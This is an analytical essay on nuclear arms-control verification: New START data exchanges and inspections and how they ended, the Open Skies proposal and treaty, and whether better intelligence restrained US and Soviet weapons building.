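The 2018 figures come from the Arms Control Association (2018), and the 2020 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The last row comes from *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a survey for the American Society of International Law. Thirty-six inspections a year over seven years add up to exactly 252, so each country evidently used its full allowance. After early 2020, notifications continued at about 2,000 a year, but no inspectors visited to check them against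 the weapons.

### What each layer catches

| Layer | What it can reveal that the others miss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Six-monthly figures | The claimed total of warheads, and weapons kept indoors | The owner may lie |
| Unique identifiers | A missile that the owner never declared, or one standing in for another | Someone has to get close enough to read them |
| Notifications | Changes between updates, and where a mobile missile should be now | The owner may leave a move out |
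| Inspections | The number of warheads on a chosen missile | Few visits, and only to declared sites |
| Satellites | Building and activity at places the owner did not declare | They cannot see through a roof or into a missile |

The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) describes the same division of labour, in which the data gave a detailed picture, inspections confirmed it, and satellites backed up both.

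The layers are much stronger together. Suppose a government keeps 20 undeclared missiles. It can easily leave them out of the database and send no notifications about them. But it also has to keep them away from every base that inspectors may visit, and avoid servicing or moving them in ways a satellite would detect. If a satellite photographs 12 mobile launchers at a base with only nine on its list, analysts have found a problem, even if they don't know the size of the whole force. The exchanges gave analysts a detailed declaration in which they could look for a single false entry, whereas before they had to estimate the total from whatever was visible.

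### How much a few inspections can find

Inspectors opened one missile per visit, but ten random visits a year gave them a good chance of detecting a violation affecting a tenth of a force of several hundred missiles. If one missile in ten carries more warheads than declared, a single check misses the violation with probability 0.9. Ten checks all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is about 65 per cent. With twenty checks it is about 88 per cent.

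Ten was also each side's yearly limit on warhead checks under New START. The last column below shows what a side would find in nine years of checks at that rate.

| Share of missiles carrying extra warheads | 10 checks (one year) | 20 checks (two years) | 90 checks (nine years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 18% | 60% |

The violation in the first row would be fairly small. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers. If all 540 are treated as missiles for simplicity, one extra warhead on every tenth would add 54 warheads, or 3.5 per cent. A government would run a 65 per cent risk of exposure each year for that gain. Overloading only a handful of missiles would be much safer but would add even fewer warheads.

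The calculation assumes that inspectors choose at random from the whole force and that every missile is available to them. It also assumes that they recognise an extra warhead when they see one, that the hosts cannot remove it after learning of the visit, and that the share of overloaded missiles stays the same. Finally, it treats each check as independent. This matters little here, because with 40 overloaded missiles in a force of 400, checking ten different missiles would find at least one overloaded missile about 66 per cent of the time.

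A more serious problem was that inspectors could not open a missile on a submarine at sea. A government could put its extra warheads there, or concentrate them at one remote base and hope that the inspectors went elsewhere. The opening briefing partly limited such cheating, because the hosts had to state the number of warheads on every deployed missile at the base before they knew which one the inspectors would pick. To hide warheads at that base, they had to commit to a false list.

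### Disputes over the figures

The largest numerical dispute under New START concerned weapons that the United States said it had converted. In February 2018, when the limits took full effect, Russia declared 1,444 warheads, 527 deployed missiles and bombers, and 779 launchers and bombers in all. The American figures were 1,350, 652 and 800. Russia objected that the United States had reached 800 only by leaving out launchers and bombers it had not properly converted. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, gives Moscow's count as 56 launch tubes for Trident submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers. It puts the excess at 101, although these add up to 97. If Russia was right, the United States was more than a tenth over the limit of 800.

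The United States rejected the claim. The governments agreed that these tubes and aircraft existed but disagreed about whether the conversions had made them unable to launch nuclear weapons. Satellite images could do little to settle this, because a disabled launch tube looks the same from above as a working one. The data exchange could not settle the dispute either, but it had narrowed it from the size of the American force to the engineering of about a hundred tubes and aircraft.

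Declarations added most to satellite imagery in counting warheads, and the years without inspections give a rough measure of how much they added. In January 2023, after almost three years without an inspection, the State Department could no longer precisely verify how many warheads Russia had deployed. It still judged, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that Russia had probably been below the limit of 1,550 at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant. American officials could still draw on nine years of checked data, satellites and, at the time, continuing Russian notifications. But with Russia declaring just one warhead below the limit, they could not be certain that it was complying. That uncertainty grows as the last checked figures age, since a country can load more warheads onto its existing missiles without building anything a satellite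 would see.

### How the exchange ended

The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. From mid-2021 they discussed restarting them but did not agree on terms. According to the American Society of International Law's survey, the United States declined to renew the pause in June 2022 and told Russia on 8 August that it intended to inspect a site. Russia then declared all its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The United States replied that nothing prevented them from coming, and that the treaty allowed such exemptions only when conditions at a particular site made a visit difficult.

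The commission was due to discuss this in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting a few days beforehand, citing the state of relations with Washington. In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in breach for refusing inspections and a new meeting. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The Foreign Ministry accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in the war in Ukraine, but said Russia would still respect the treaty's limits.

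The exchange of information ended in stages. ExchangeMonitor's *US still waiting for Russia to explain* (2023) reported that Mallory Stewart, the American official in charge of arms control, said on 27 February that Russian notifications had arrived that day. They stopped on 28 February. The United States withheld its own six-monthly data in March and most of its notifications from 1 June. It called these steps reversible countermeasures, meant to bring Russia back. *US Will No Longer Alert Russia to Any Missile Changes* (2023) lists telemetry and updates on the status and location of missiles and launchers among the items withheld.

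| Information | From Russia to the United States | From the United States to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors see, including warhead counts on chosen missiles | Ended March 2020 | Ended March 2020 |
| Six-monthly figures with types and locations | Last set describes 1 September 2022 | Withheld from March 2023; Washington published bare totals for 1 March 2023 |
| Notifications of movements and changes of status, including new identifiers | Ended 28 February 2023 | Ended 1 June 2023 |
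| Telemetry from test launches | Ended with the suspension | Ended 1 June 2023 |
| Answers to questions in the commission | No session after Russia called off the one in November 2022 | The same |

Two older notification agreements are separate from New START. The United States said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement. Russia also promised to continue launch notices. These notices help prevent a test from looking like an attack, but they do not show how many weapons either country has.

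New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its data exchanges had stopped almost three years earlier and its inspections almost six, so the expiry mainly removed the legal limits. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said later that month that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). Neither country can check such a pledge by counting the other's warheads. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms-control official, told Fox News (2026) that each could add several hundred warheads to the missiles and bombers it already has.

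Shortly after the treaty expired, Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that negotiators meeting in the United Arab Emirates had agreed to start new arms talks quickly. They also restored high-level military contacts, which do not involve exchanging figures on nuclear forces. On 20 October, however, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue on strategic weapons. The Moscow newspaper Vedomosti quoted him as saying that contacts amounted to occasional meetings of senior officials at international events.

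On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Ryabkov told the Russian news agency Interfax that he saw no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, either with the United States alone or with both the United States and China. Neither Washington nor Moscow had announced a return to data exchanges or inspections.

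## The Open Skies proposal and treaty

Eisenhower proposed a data exchange with the Soviet Union 24 years before SALT II produced one. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), delivered at a summit on 21 July, he suggested that each country give the other "a complete blueprint" of its military establishments and then let the other's aircraft photograph them. He said this would guard against surprise attack and make disarmament easier. The Soviet Union refused, but in 1992 Russia and 23 other countries signed the Open Skies treaty, which built on his proposal for aerial photography.

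### Why Moscow refused in 1955

The proposal came from a panel of experts convened by Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's advisers. According to *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990), the panel believed that the United States led in most kinds of military power but could lose much of that lead within five years. It wanted to test Soviet intentions. If Soviet leaders refused inspection, Washington could conclude that they were not serious about disarmament and spend heavily to stay ahead.

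Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, promised at the conference table to study the plan, but Khrushchev rejected it at the buffet afterwards. The American ambassador Charles Bohlen recorded in his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) that the reaction was "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. Over the next few months, the Soviets also objected that the plan did not reduce any weapons and left out American bases in other countries. Bulganin also said that both countries were large enough to hide anything from a camera, which is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's complaint that the flights amounted to espionage.

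The Soviet Union had less to gain from the exchange because it already knew much more about its rival. Muszyński-Sulima points out that the KGB had little trouble penetrating the American government. In *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg quotes Eisenhower as saying that the flights would help the United States more "because we knew very little about their installations". Trachtenberg argues that the administration assumed the Soviets would refuse and treated arms control largely as public relations. He also cites LeMay, who said he could mount a surprise attack on the Soviet Union no matter how many flights the Soviets made.

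The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), which records a White House meeting a week after the summit, suggests that Eisenhower was more sincere than this. He said he had offered to accept the Soviet plan for inspectors on the ground if Khrushchev would accept the flights. When Khrushchev complained about proposals made only for propaganda, Eisenhower challenged him to take up this one. He may well have wanted the agreement while knowing that it favoured his own side.

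Sergei Khrushchev (2000) gives another reason for his father's refusal, which was fear that the West might attack if it found out how weak the Soviet Union was. Eisenhower had given Nikita Khrushchev a brochure of photographs taken from six miles up, ending with one of a man reading a newspaper in his courtyard. The brochure convinced him that American aircraft must never fly over his country.

This is a son's recollection 45 years later, but it fits with how Khrushchev then exaggerated his missile force for several years. His fear was also reasonable, since American war plans allowed for striking first. However, his refusal made Western governments suspect that the Soviet Union was hiding something very dangerous.

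### How a treaty flight works

In 1989 President George Bush, who had headed the CIA at the time of Team B, revived the idea and extended it to all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Open Skies* describes. By then the Soviet Union had far too many protected missiles for photographs to expose it to a disarming first strike. The negotiators kept the flights but dropped the blueprints. Ratification took nearly ten years, and the treaty came into force on 1 January 2002.

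Each member must accept a quota of flights every year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Open Skies* gives the original quotas as 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 each for several countries, including France and Germany. No member has the right to make more flights than it must accept, or to use more than half of another member's quota. Spain, for example, accepts four flights, so no single country can make more than two of them.

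The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) sets out a strict timetable for each flight.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 72 hours before arrival | The observing country announces its visit to the host and to all other members |
| Within 24 hours of that notice | The host replies and says whether it will supply the aircraft itself |
| After arrival | Inspectors check the aircraft and its cameras, and normally finish at least four hours before the flight |
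| At least 24 hours before the flight | The observers hand over their route, and the host has four hours to accept it or propose changes |
| Within 96 hours of arrival | The observers complete the flight |
| Within seven days of leaving | The observing country sends every member a report signed by both sides |

The host may ask for a different route because of bad weather, a closed airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but it may not put any part of its territory off limits. The host's officers fly on the observers' aircraft and watch them operate the equipment. If the host supplies the aircraft, the observing country puts its own people on board. That option removes the host's fear of hidden equipment, but the observers may worry that someone has tampered with the cameras, so they have the right to inspect the sensors.

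The treaty limits cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, about five times finer than the last Corona satellites achieved. Infrared scanners may resolve 50 centimetres, and radar three metres. All this equipment must be commercially available to every member. The aircraft may not intercept radio signals or send pictures home during the flight, and covers block the cameras on the way in and out of the country.

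After the flight, both sides watch as the film goes into a sealed container, and both have the right to be present when it is developed. The host can then have a full copy, and any other member can request one.

These rules are a compromise between transparency and security. Observers can photograph any military base, but they cannot record its radar signals or circle over one place. Three days' notice also gives the host time to move a mobile missile under a roof.

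### What the flights added

By 2002 American satellites had been photographing Russian missile sites for four decades, so Open Skies flights were unlikely to produce a correction like that of September 1961. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* notes that the flights were mainly valuable to countries without satellites. A small country did not need its own aircraft, because it could join another member's flight or borrow a plane.

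Governments could also show each other the pictures. Unlike a secret satellite photograph, an Open Skies picture revealed nothing about the camera, and the host country already had a copy. The Wilson Quarterly (2021) calls the images "tamper-proof" evidence available to all members. However, the treaty restricts their use to its own purposes, so governments shared them mainly with each other and not with the press.

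The flights also brought military crews together. The 500th, made by the Benelux countries over Bosnia and Herzegovina, carried observers from Canada, Norway and the Czech Republic, according to *500th flight marks milestone in Open Skies treaty* (2008), from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). In a later article, the OSCE credited the treaty with promoting "a culture of co-operation" between armed forces that had once been rivals. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure, and the judgement comes from the organisation that hosts the treaty's commission.

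Flights under the treaty began in August 2002 and reached 500 in August 2008 and 836 by December 2011. The Congressional Research Service (2019) counted 1,500 by early October 2019. That is about 83 a year in the first six years and about 85 a year after 2011, so members kept flying at about the same average rate after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. *Open Skies in turbulence*, an article on the treaty's early record, says one flight could typically cover 30 to 50 military sites.

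During the Ukraine crisis of 2014, treaty members flew over Ukraine and the neighbouring part of Russia. A flight with three days' notice could document a slow build-up near the border but was poorly suited to an event as quick as the seizure of Crimea. The flights also did not prevent Russia from sending forces into eastern Ukraine. The flight totals show that governments found the treaty worth using, but a change in what governments believed or did would be stronger evidence of its effect.

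### Georgia, Kaliningrad and the two withdrawals

The longest dispute was over the treaty's rule that aircraft must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any country that is not a member. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. From 2010 it used the rule to keep flights away from its border with them, as SIPRI explains. The United States and other members considered both regions part of Georgia, a treaty member, so in their view the rule did not apply.

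Russia's ban on flights in the strip probably hid little. The treaty lets cameras cover the ground up to 50 kilometres on either side of the aircraft, so a plane outside the strip could still photograph much of it at an angle. But a member that accepted the ban would have seemed to accept that Abkhazia and South Ossetia were states. The United States also complained about a refuelling airfield in Crimea, which other members could hardly use without seeming to accept that Crimea was Russian. Both disputes involved the status of territory, which more photographs could not have settled.

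The restriction over Kaliningrad, a heavily militarised Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, had more practical effect. Russia had limited flights there to 500 kilometres since 2014, after a long Polish flight that it said had disrupted civil aviation. Observers could still fly over the territory, although American officials said that Russia was preventing this. The limit meant that they could see less on each flight, and every extra flight used up more of the quota.

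In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the treaty. It cited these restrictions and, The Moscow Times (2020) reported, accused Russia of having "weaponized" the flights. *The Open Skies Treaty* (The Moscow Times, 2021) adds that the administration believed Russia was using the flights to target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. The complaint was as much about the treaty itself as about Russian conduct, because the treaty allows a member to photograph any point on another's territory.

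Several European governments, including those of France and Germany, replied that they shared the concerns about Russia but still found the treaty useful and would continue to apply it. The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, according to the defence publication Janes.

America's allies could still fly over Russia, which could no longer fly over the United States. Moscow asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their pictures to Washington. In January 2021 Russia announced that it would leave too, citing a "lack of progress" in keeping the treaty working (The Moscow Times, *Russia Says Leaving Open Skies Military Treaty*, 2021). The Biden administration then decided not to rejoin. Putin signed the withdrawal law in June, and Russia's membership ended on 18 December 2021. *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021) reports concern that the treaty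 might lose its rationale without Russia.

The treaty still has 32 members, and the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* describes monthly meetings in Vienna. Flights also continue. In 2026 Bosnia's defence ministry announced a German flight for May (Dnevni avaz, 2026), a Turkish flight for June and a Romanian flight for September (RTV Slon, 2026). The German aircraft was to carry representatives of four other countries.

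The remaining members may no longer fly over Russia or the United States. Most are NATO allies with little reason to fear one another. The main exception is Belarus, from which Russian forces invaded Ukraine in 2022. The flights preserve trained crews, certified aircraft and an agreed procedure, which would make it easier to bring Russia back, but they do very little to correct anyone's view of a rival.

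### Bought pictures and agreed flights

Commercial satellites now provide most of the information that the treaty once did. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that anyone can buy satellite pictures at 25-centimetre resolution, slightly sharper than the treaty allows. Satellite photography involves no quotas or formal notice to the host country, and buyers can usually publish the pictures, as the researchers who found China's silo fields did. Commercial pictures of Russian forces gathering around Ukraine appeared in newspapers in the months before the full-scale invasion and reached far more people than Open Skies photographs would have.

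Purchased images are easier to dispute, however. A government can claim that a company misdated or altered an image, but it would find that much harder to say about film its own officers had watched from the camera to the developing room. The buyer also depends on a seller, whose government may restrict what it sells and to whom. By contrast, the treaty gives a member with no satellites or aircraft a legal right to copies of the images taken under it.

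The larger difference is that an Open Skies request also reveals whether a country is willing to be observed, while a satellite picture shows only what is on the ground. Under the treaty, a host that prohibits a flight must explain why in writing to every other member within seven days. Russia's neighbours therefore knew exactly where it had stopped cooperating, and could ask why. Commercial satellites would have photographed the same strip of the Georgian border without causing a dispute or warning the neighbours that Russia had stopped cooperating.

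But a host's consent to flights was only modest evidence of its intentions. Russia accepted them for almost twenty years, during which it fought Georgia and annexed Crimea. Its withdrawal from the treaty was also hard to interpret. The withdrawal took effect less than ten weeks before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Russia had announced it eleven months earlier, after the United States had left.

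## Whether better information changed what governments built

Muszyński-Sulima argues that satellites both corrected the estimates and eased the rivalry itself through greater transparency. Testing whether this transparency also reduced arming would require knowing what the two governments would have built without it. Procurement records cannot show that, because they cover only what the governments built once they could see each other. A force that kept growing might have grown even faster without the transparency, while one that stopped growing might have stopped anyway because the money ran out or the generals had what they wanted.

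Historians have partial substitutes. They can compare what the armed services asked for with what they got, check whether plans changed when the estimates changed, and weigh the reasons officials gave. New START offers another comparison because its data exchanges stopped three years before its limits expired.

### Kennedy's missile programme

John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the missile gap. On 6 February 1961 his new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that he had found no such gap, and the White House denied that anyone had reached a conclusion. Seven weeks later Kennedy asked Congress for money to build missiles faster. He wanted 29 submarines armed with Polaris missiles by the end of 1964, and he wanted to double factory capacity for Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM that could be kept ready to fire in its silo. The intelligence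 agencies still expected a Soviet force of hundreds of missiles, so this request is poor evidence that Kennedy ignored better information.

McNamara's decisions after September 1961 are a better test. By then the agencies had cut the midpoint of their forecast for mid-1963 from 225 Soviet launchers to 100. The American programme still grew, although it should have shrunk if it was following the estimate. The plans that McNamara took to Congress early in 1962 led to a fleet of 41 submarines, and at the end of 1964 he settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1978 the United States was still declaring 656 submarine launchers and 1,054 ICBM launchers, which were the 1,000 Minutemen and 54 larger Titans.

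Eisenhower's last budget provided for 19 Polaris submarines and roughly 500 Minuteman missiles, when the head of the CIA expected 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The American plan then roughly doubled while the estimate of the Soviet force fell by three-quarters.

Part of the difference came from the change of president. Eisenhower distrusted large defence budgets, and Kennedy had promised to do more on defence. The new missiles also replaced older weapons, including more than a thousand B-47 medium bombers that left service by 1966. A missile in a silo or on a submarine was much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than a bomber on an airfield, which was a good reason to want one whatever the Soviet Union had.

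The evidence for restraint is in the weapons requests that were rejected. The Air Force proposed up to about 3,000 Minuteman missiles, and General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at Strategic Air Command, spoke of 10,000. The Navy wanted about 45 Polaris submarines. McNamara refused all of these. He also dropped a plan to put some Minuteman missiles on trains, cut the new B-70 bomber to a few prototypes and declined to spend extra money that Congress had voted for bombers. He would have found it much harder to refuse the Air Force if photographs had shown several hundred Soviet launchers.

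But McNamara also refused because he judged a force by how much damage each additional missile could do, and his analysts found that the gain fell steeply once the United States could destroy most large Soviet cities. That argument would have limited the force under the old estimates too. He had also cut back the B-70 in March 1961, six months before the estimate came down.

The number he did accept seems to have owed much to politics. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam writes that McNamara agreed with White House aides who argued that 450 Minuteman missiles would do as well as the 950 he was requesting. When Kennedy asked why he still wanted 950, McNamara said Congress would not accept fewer. The story is second-hand, but Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in Kennedy's White House, offers a similar explanation in *A Thousand Days* (1965). He thought McNamara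 was already fighting the Air Force over the B-70 and may have felt unable to cut its missiles further. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the most thorough study of the programme, also attributes the total mainly to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the services and Congress.

The Minuteman programme was also already under way when the estimate fell. The missile had made its first test flight in February 1961, and builders had been working on silos in Montana for six months. Cancelling the silos would have eliminated jobs and taken weapons away from a president who had promised more. The new estimate probably helped McNamara resist the largest requests, but it did not persuade him to build fewer missiles than Eisenhower had planned.

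### Johnson's testimony

Lyndon Johnson's remark of March 1967 about the value of space photography is the most quoted evidence that satellites changed what the United States built. He said that the government now knew how many missiles the enemy had, and that its earlier guesses had been "way off". As a result, he said, the country had been building things it did not need and harbouring needless fears.

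Johnson was well placed to judge, having led the Senate during the missile-gap hearings and been president when McNamara settled the size of the Minuteman force. He had asked his audience not to quote him, which makes it less likely that he was choosing his words for effect. But he had championed the space programme for a decade and was defending its cost. He did not say which weapons had been unnecessary or name any he had cancelled because of the photographs, and the Minuteman force reached its full strength of 1,000 missiles the month after he spoke.

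His confidence applied only to the count at the time. The Soviet Union was adding ICBM launchers much faster than American officials had forecast, so the estimates of the mid-1960s were proving too low, whereas earlier ones had been too high. The remark is good evidence that a president believed the earlier fears had wasted money, but it does not show that better information stopped the waste.

McNamara gave a more exact account in a speech in San Francisco that September. In 1961, he said, the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but could have built a great many. He had no evidence that it intended to but could not rule it out, so the United States built up its own force as insurance. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about *planned* Soviet forces.

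Photographs of a rival's current missiles are of limited use in setting a budget, because a missile force takes years to build and planners have to compare it with the force the rival will have by then. Muszyński-Sulima's argument starts from the realist theory of international relations, in which a state that cannot know a rival's intentions prepares to counter its potential. On that theory, proof that the Soviet Union had four launchers in 1961 would not have been enough to stop Minuteman.

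McNamara's explanation was also convenient for him, because it attributed the size of the force to uncertainty rather than to a bargain with Congress. It is hard to reconcile with Halberstam's story, in which McNamara already thought 450 missiles would be enough. Uncertainty and politics may both have played a part, with uncertainty about the future making it easy to defend a number that politics had set.

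### What the Gilpatric speech cost Khrushchev

On 21 October 1961, a month after the new estimate, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told a meeting of American business leaders in Virginia that the United States was well ahead. He listed its bombers, ICBMs and missile submarines. He said the United States could strike back after a Soviet surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. Without mentioning satellites, he added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take Soviet boasts at face value.

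The administration wanted to reassure its allies during the Berlin crisis and to warn Khrushchev against relying on a bluff. Two days after Gilpatric's speech, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a Communist Party congress in Moscow that Gilpatric was threatening the Soviet Union. On 17 October, before the speech, Khrushchev had already withdrawn his deadline for a Berlin settlement and announced the test of an enormous hydrogen bomb, so the speech caused neither decision.

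Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence office at the time, makes the best-known case for a more serious consequence in *To Move a Nation* (1967). He argues that Soviet leaders, who had always known they were behind, were frightened to learn that the Americans knew it too. In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The plan called for 24 launchers for missiles with a range of about 1,100 nautical miles and 16 for missiles with twice that range. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers at home that summer by the later American count, so the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of land-based launchers able to hit the United States. Deploying to Cuba was also much quicker than waiting for new ICBMs, which were late and unreliable.

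The timing fits, but seven months separate the speech from the decision, and Khrushchev had other reasons. The United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow its government. It had also placed missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. In his memoirs Khrushchev put the defence of Cuba first, though he added that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power. Hilsman, in Washington, was inferring Soviet motives. At most, one can reasonably say that the speech of October 1961 removed an alternative, because Khrushchev could no longer threaten Americans with a large force that they mistakenly believed he had.

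The evidence is similar for the Soviet build-up that followed, from 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963 to 1,371 in mid-1970. After Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. The Soviet government approved the SS-11, the small ICBM that accounted for most of the increase, in March 1963, five months after the crisis. That sequence suggests that exposure and humiliation pushed Soviet leaders to build the force they had pretended to have.

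The Soviets might have built up their missile force anyway. Any Soviet government would have noticed Kennedy's 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which Washington announced openly. Rival Soviet design bureaus were competing for orders, and Leonid Brezhnev, who took power in October 1964, was more generous to the armed forces than Khrushchev had been. These causes would have operated without Gilpatric's speech, though not without the American build-up, which was under way before he spoke.

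Whatever the speech contributed, the episode shows why observation may fail to remedy an arms race. A bluff frightens the other side into arming, but it also spares the bluffer the expense of building weapons. Exposing the bluff can therefore calm the stronger state while giving the weaker one a reason to build what it had only claimed to have. The weaker state may also fear attack more, and in 1961 that fear was realistic, given Kaysen's study of a first strike.

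Washington could have softened this effect by keeping quiet. American officials had learned from the photographs how weak the Soviet Union was, and the speech revealed that weakness to everyone else, including Soviet allies and the Soviet generals whose budgets Khrushchev had been cutting. But the secret would have been hard to keep in a democracy arguing loudly about a missile gap, and silence would have left the exaggerated estimates in circulation.

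### The launcher freeze of 1972

The Interim Agreement of 1972 is the clearest case of an arms limit that depended on accurate counts. It barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers for five years. A silo takes many months to dig, so a satellite that passes over repeatedly will very probably photograph a new one during construction. By the American count, the freeze left the Soviet Union with 1,618 ICBM launchers, built or under construction, and the United States with 1,054. No American government would have signed such an agreement on the evidence available in 1960, when forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers for the same year differed by several hundred.

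The Soviet Union kept to the agreement. It could add submarine missiles only by retiring older launchers, and the totals it declared in 1978 fit this rule. Its submarine missiles had risen by 210, from the agreed starting figure of 740 to 950, while its ICBM launchers had fallen by 220. By contrast, it had added an average of 183 ICBM launchers a year between mid-1963 and mid-1970.

It is uncertain how much of that change the agreement produced. The Soviet Union had already slowed construction of new silos before the signing, and the United States gave up nothing it wanted, since it had no plans to build more launchers. The freeze may have turned a pause into a commitment. That was still useful, because an earlier pause had misled American forecasters and this one lasted.

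Neither government stopped arming, though. The agreement set no limit on warheads or accuracy, which satellites could not measure, and the United States was already replacing single warheads with MIRVs. It declared 550 ICBM launchers and 496 submarine missile launchers with MIRVs as of November 1978. At three warheads for each Minuteman III and about ten for each Poseidon, the submarine missile that followed Polaris, those launchers could deliver about 6,600 warheads.

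| American missiles in 1978 | Launchers | Warheads with one per missile | Warheads with MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs without MIRVs | 504 | 504 | 504 |
| ICBMs with MIRVs | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Submarine missiles without MIRVs | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Submarine missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 496 | about 4,960 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | about 7,270 |

The older submarine missiles each carried a cluster of warheads for a single target, which the table lists as one. The number of separate targets these missiles could hit more than quadrupled without any new launchers. The Soviet Union followed a few years later with larger missiles that carried up to ten warheads each.

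The United States decided on MIRVs in 1964 and fielded the first in 1970, so the 1972 freeze did not cause them. But the treaties signed that year did provide a useful test of whether a smaller threat reduces procurement. Washington had justified MIRVs largely as a response to Soviet missile defences, including the one it feared at Tallinn. The ABM Treaty limited the Soviet Union to 200 interceptors, and a 1974 protocol lowered the limit to 100. This removed the main justification for MIRVs, and satellites could verify the limits. The United States nevertheless completed the programme, now mainly to cover more targets and to offset the Soviet lead in launchers. Henry Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully a few years earlier.

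The ABM Treaty did more to stop construction than the launcher freeze did. Both governments abandoned any plans for a national missile defence, and the United States closed its only site in 1976. The cost of missile defence and doubts about whether it worked made this easier.

The cuts after 1987 were far larger but are even harder to attribute to better information. The world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from more than 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025 (Fox News, 2026). Over the same period, Gorbachev gave up the contest with the West, the Soviet Union dissolved, and Russia could not afford the forces it inherited. Inspections and data exchanges came at the same time as these changes, so their separate effect cannot be determined from the totals.

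One set of reductions went ahead without data exchanges or inspections. In 1991 President George Bush withdrew and destroyed thousands of short-range nuclear weapons on his own initiative, and Gorbachev promised to do the same. DiNanno's *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* (2026) cites this episode as a failure, accusing Russia of keeping and later expanding the weapons it had promised to remove. Independent estimates put the Russian stock far below the Soviet stock of 1991, so the accusation seems too sweeping. But without data or inspections neither side could settle the matter, and 35 years later the United States was using it as an argument against extending New START. Political change was enough to bring about the reductions, though verification would have helped to preserve confidence afterwards.

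### Force levels after New START

New START offers a test of what happens when governments lose information about each other's forces. Russia and then the United States stopped supplying data in 2023. If reliable data had been holding forces down, they should have begun to rise after that. If the legal limits mattered more, forces should not have risen until the treaty expired in February 2026.

Forces stayed close to the limits during the years without data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes American compliance reports that found no "large-scale activity above the Treaty limits" by Russia. The report covering 2024 added that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year. American analysts reached this judgement with their own technical means, so they could still estimate the count after inspections ended, though with less certainty.

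The American debate about expanding the nuclear arsenal shifted more than the arsenal itself. Late in 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended a broad range of options for a larger arsenal. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms-control official, warned that the United States might need to deploy more weapons in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. But the nuclear guidance the Biden administration published that year did not call for an increase. The missing Russian data may have strengthened the case for expansion, but the growth of China's arsenal strengthened it at least as much.

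In September 2025 Putin made the first offer on what should replace the limits. He said Russia would keep observing them for one year after they expired if the United States did too. The offer included no verification. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he wrote that the United States should instead negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Russia made its promise of restraint six days later.

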